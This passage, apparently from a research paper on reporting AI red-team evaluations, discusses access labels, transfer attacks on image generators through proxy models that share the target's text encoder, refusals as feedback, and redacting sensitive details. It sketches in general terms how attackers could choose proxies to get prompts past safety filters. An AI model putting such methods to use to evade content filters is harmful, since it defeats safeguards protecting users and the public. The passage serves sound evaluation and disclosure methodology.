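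The card covers several items in the access statement, including the system's version, the time available and the evaluators' computing resources. But its first question about access is whether the auditor had black-box, grey-box or white-box access, and the right label is disputed when an evaluator has used a public copy of the target's encoder. The access questions also don't cover the use of a proxy, the parts it shares with the target or the information in a refusal. An evaluator of an image generator could use the card for general context and put the access statement under the first access question.

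### Convenience

Researchers do need short labels, partly to search for related work. Suya and colleagues, for example, found papers for their survey with keywords that included "black-box". A title or abstract also has no room for eight items. Staufer and colleagues' interviews suggest that policymakers have little time for technical reports and often read them only at a high level.

Evaluators can keep the label if they put the statement next to it, as Biggio and Roli did with their four items for classifiers.

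A slightly longer label would help in abstracts, such as "transfer attack, no queries, encoder match unknown", which covers the details that usually cause confusion. "Query-free", the term Zhuang and colleagues chose for QF-Attack, is also better than a colour term such as "black-box" because it specifies the access that the attacker did not use.

The statement takes time to prepare, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that full reporting could burden small organisations and urgent evaluations. But most of the work is keeping records. An evaluator can write down the number of requests in a few seconds during a test, but may be unable to reconstruct it a year later. If time is very short, evaluators should report the counts of prompts, queries and attempts first, because readers can't find them anywhere else.

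### Disclosure and security

A more serious objection is that a full statement could help attackers. If an evaluator reports that a particular version of a service uses the same encoder as a public model, and that prompts developed on that model often succeed against the service, attackers learn which proxy to use. A detailed account of what can be learned from refusals could also show them where to look for feedback.

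Most of the statement carries little of this risk, because the number of prompts, the rule for choosing them, the number of attempts and the judge's error rate are of little use to someone trying to get past a filter. They are also the items readers need most to tell a strong result from a lucky one. The prompts themselves don't belong in the statement.

For the sensitive items, Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction, which companies already use in other kinds of disclosure. An evaluator can withhold a detail but still report how it matters to the test. For example, "The proxy has the same text encoder as the target; we have withheld its name" lets a reader classify the test under any of the definitions. If the evaluator deletes the whole line, the reader may assume that the encoder was different. An evaluator could also wait for the company to fix a weakness before naming the affected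 version.

Developers want favourable results, as Staufer and colleagues point out, and a company could hide a weak test by claiming that security requires redactions. An outside reviewer who sees the full statement and the request log, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, can check that the redactions are reasonable. Casper and colleagues describe similar arrangements in finance, where auditors see sensitive records under contract. Without such a check, readers have to trust that the evaluator's statement is accurate.

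Casper and colleagues discuss another arrangement that could make transfer tests more informative. A developer gives auditors full access to a mock version of its system, and the auditors use it to prepare tests that then run on the real one. For an image service, the mock version would be a proxy with a known relation to the target. The company could build it with the real text encoder for one test and a different encoder for another, without publishing either encoder, and the evaluator could measure how much sharing the target's encoder affects transfer.
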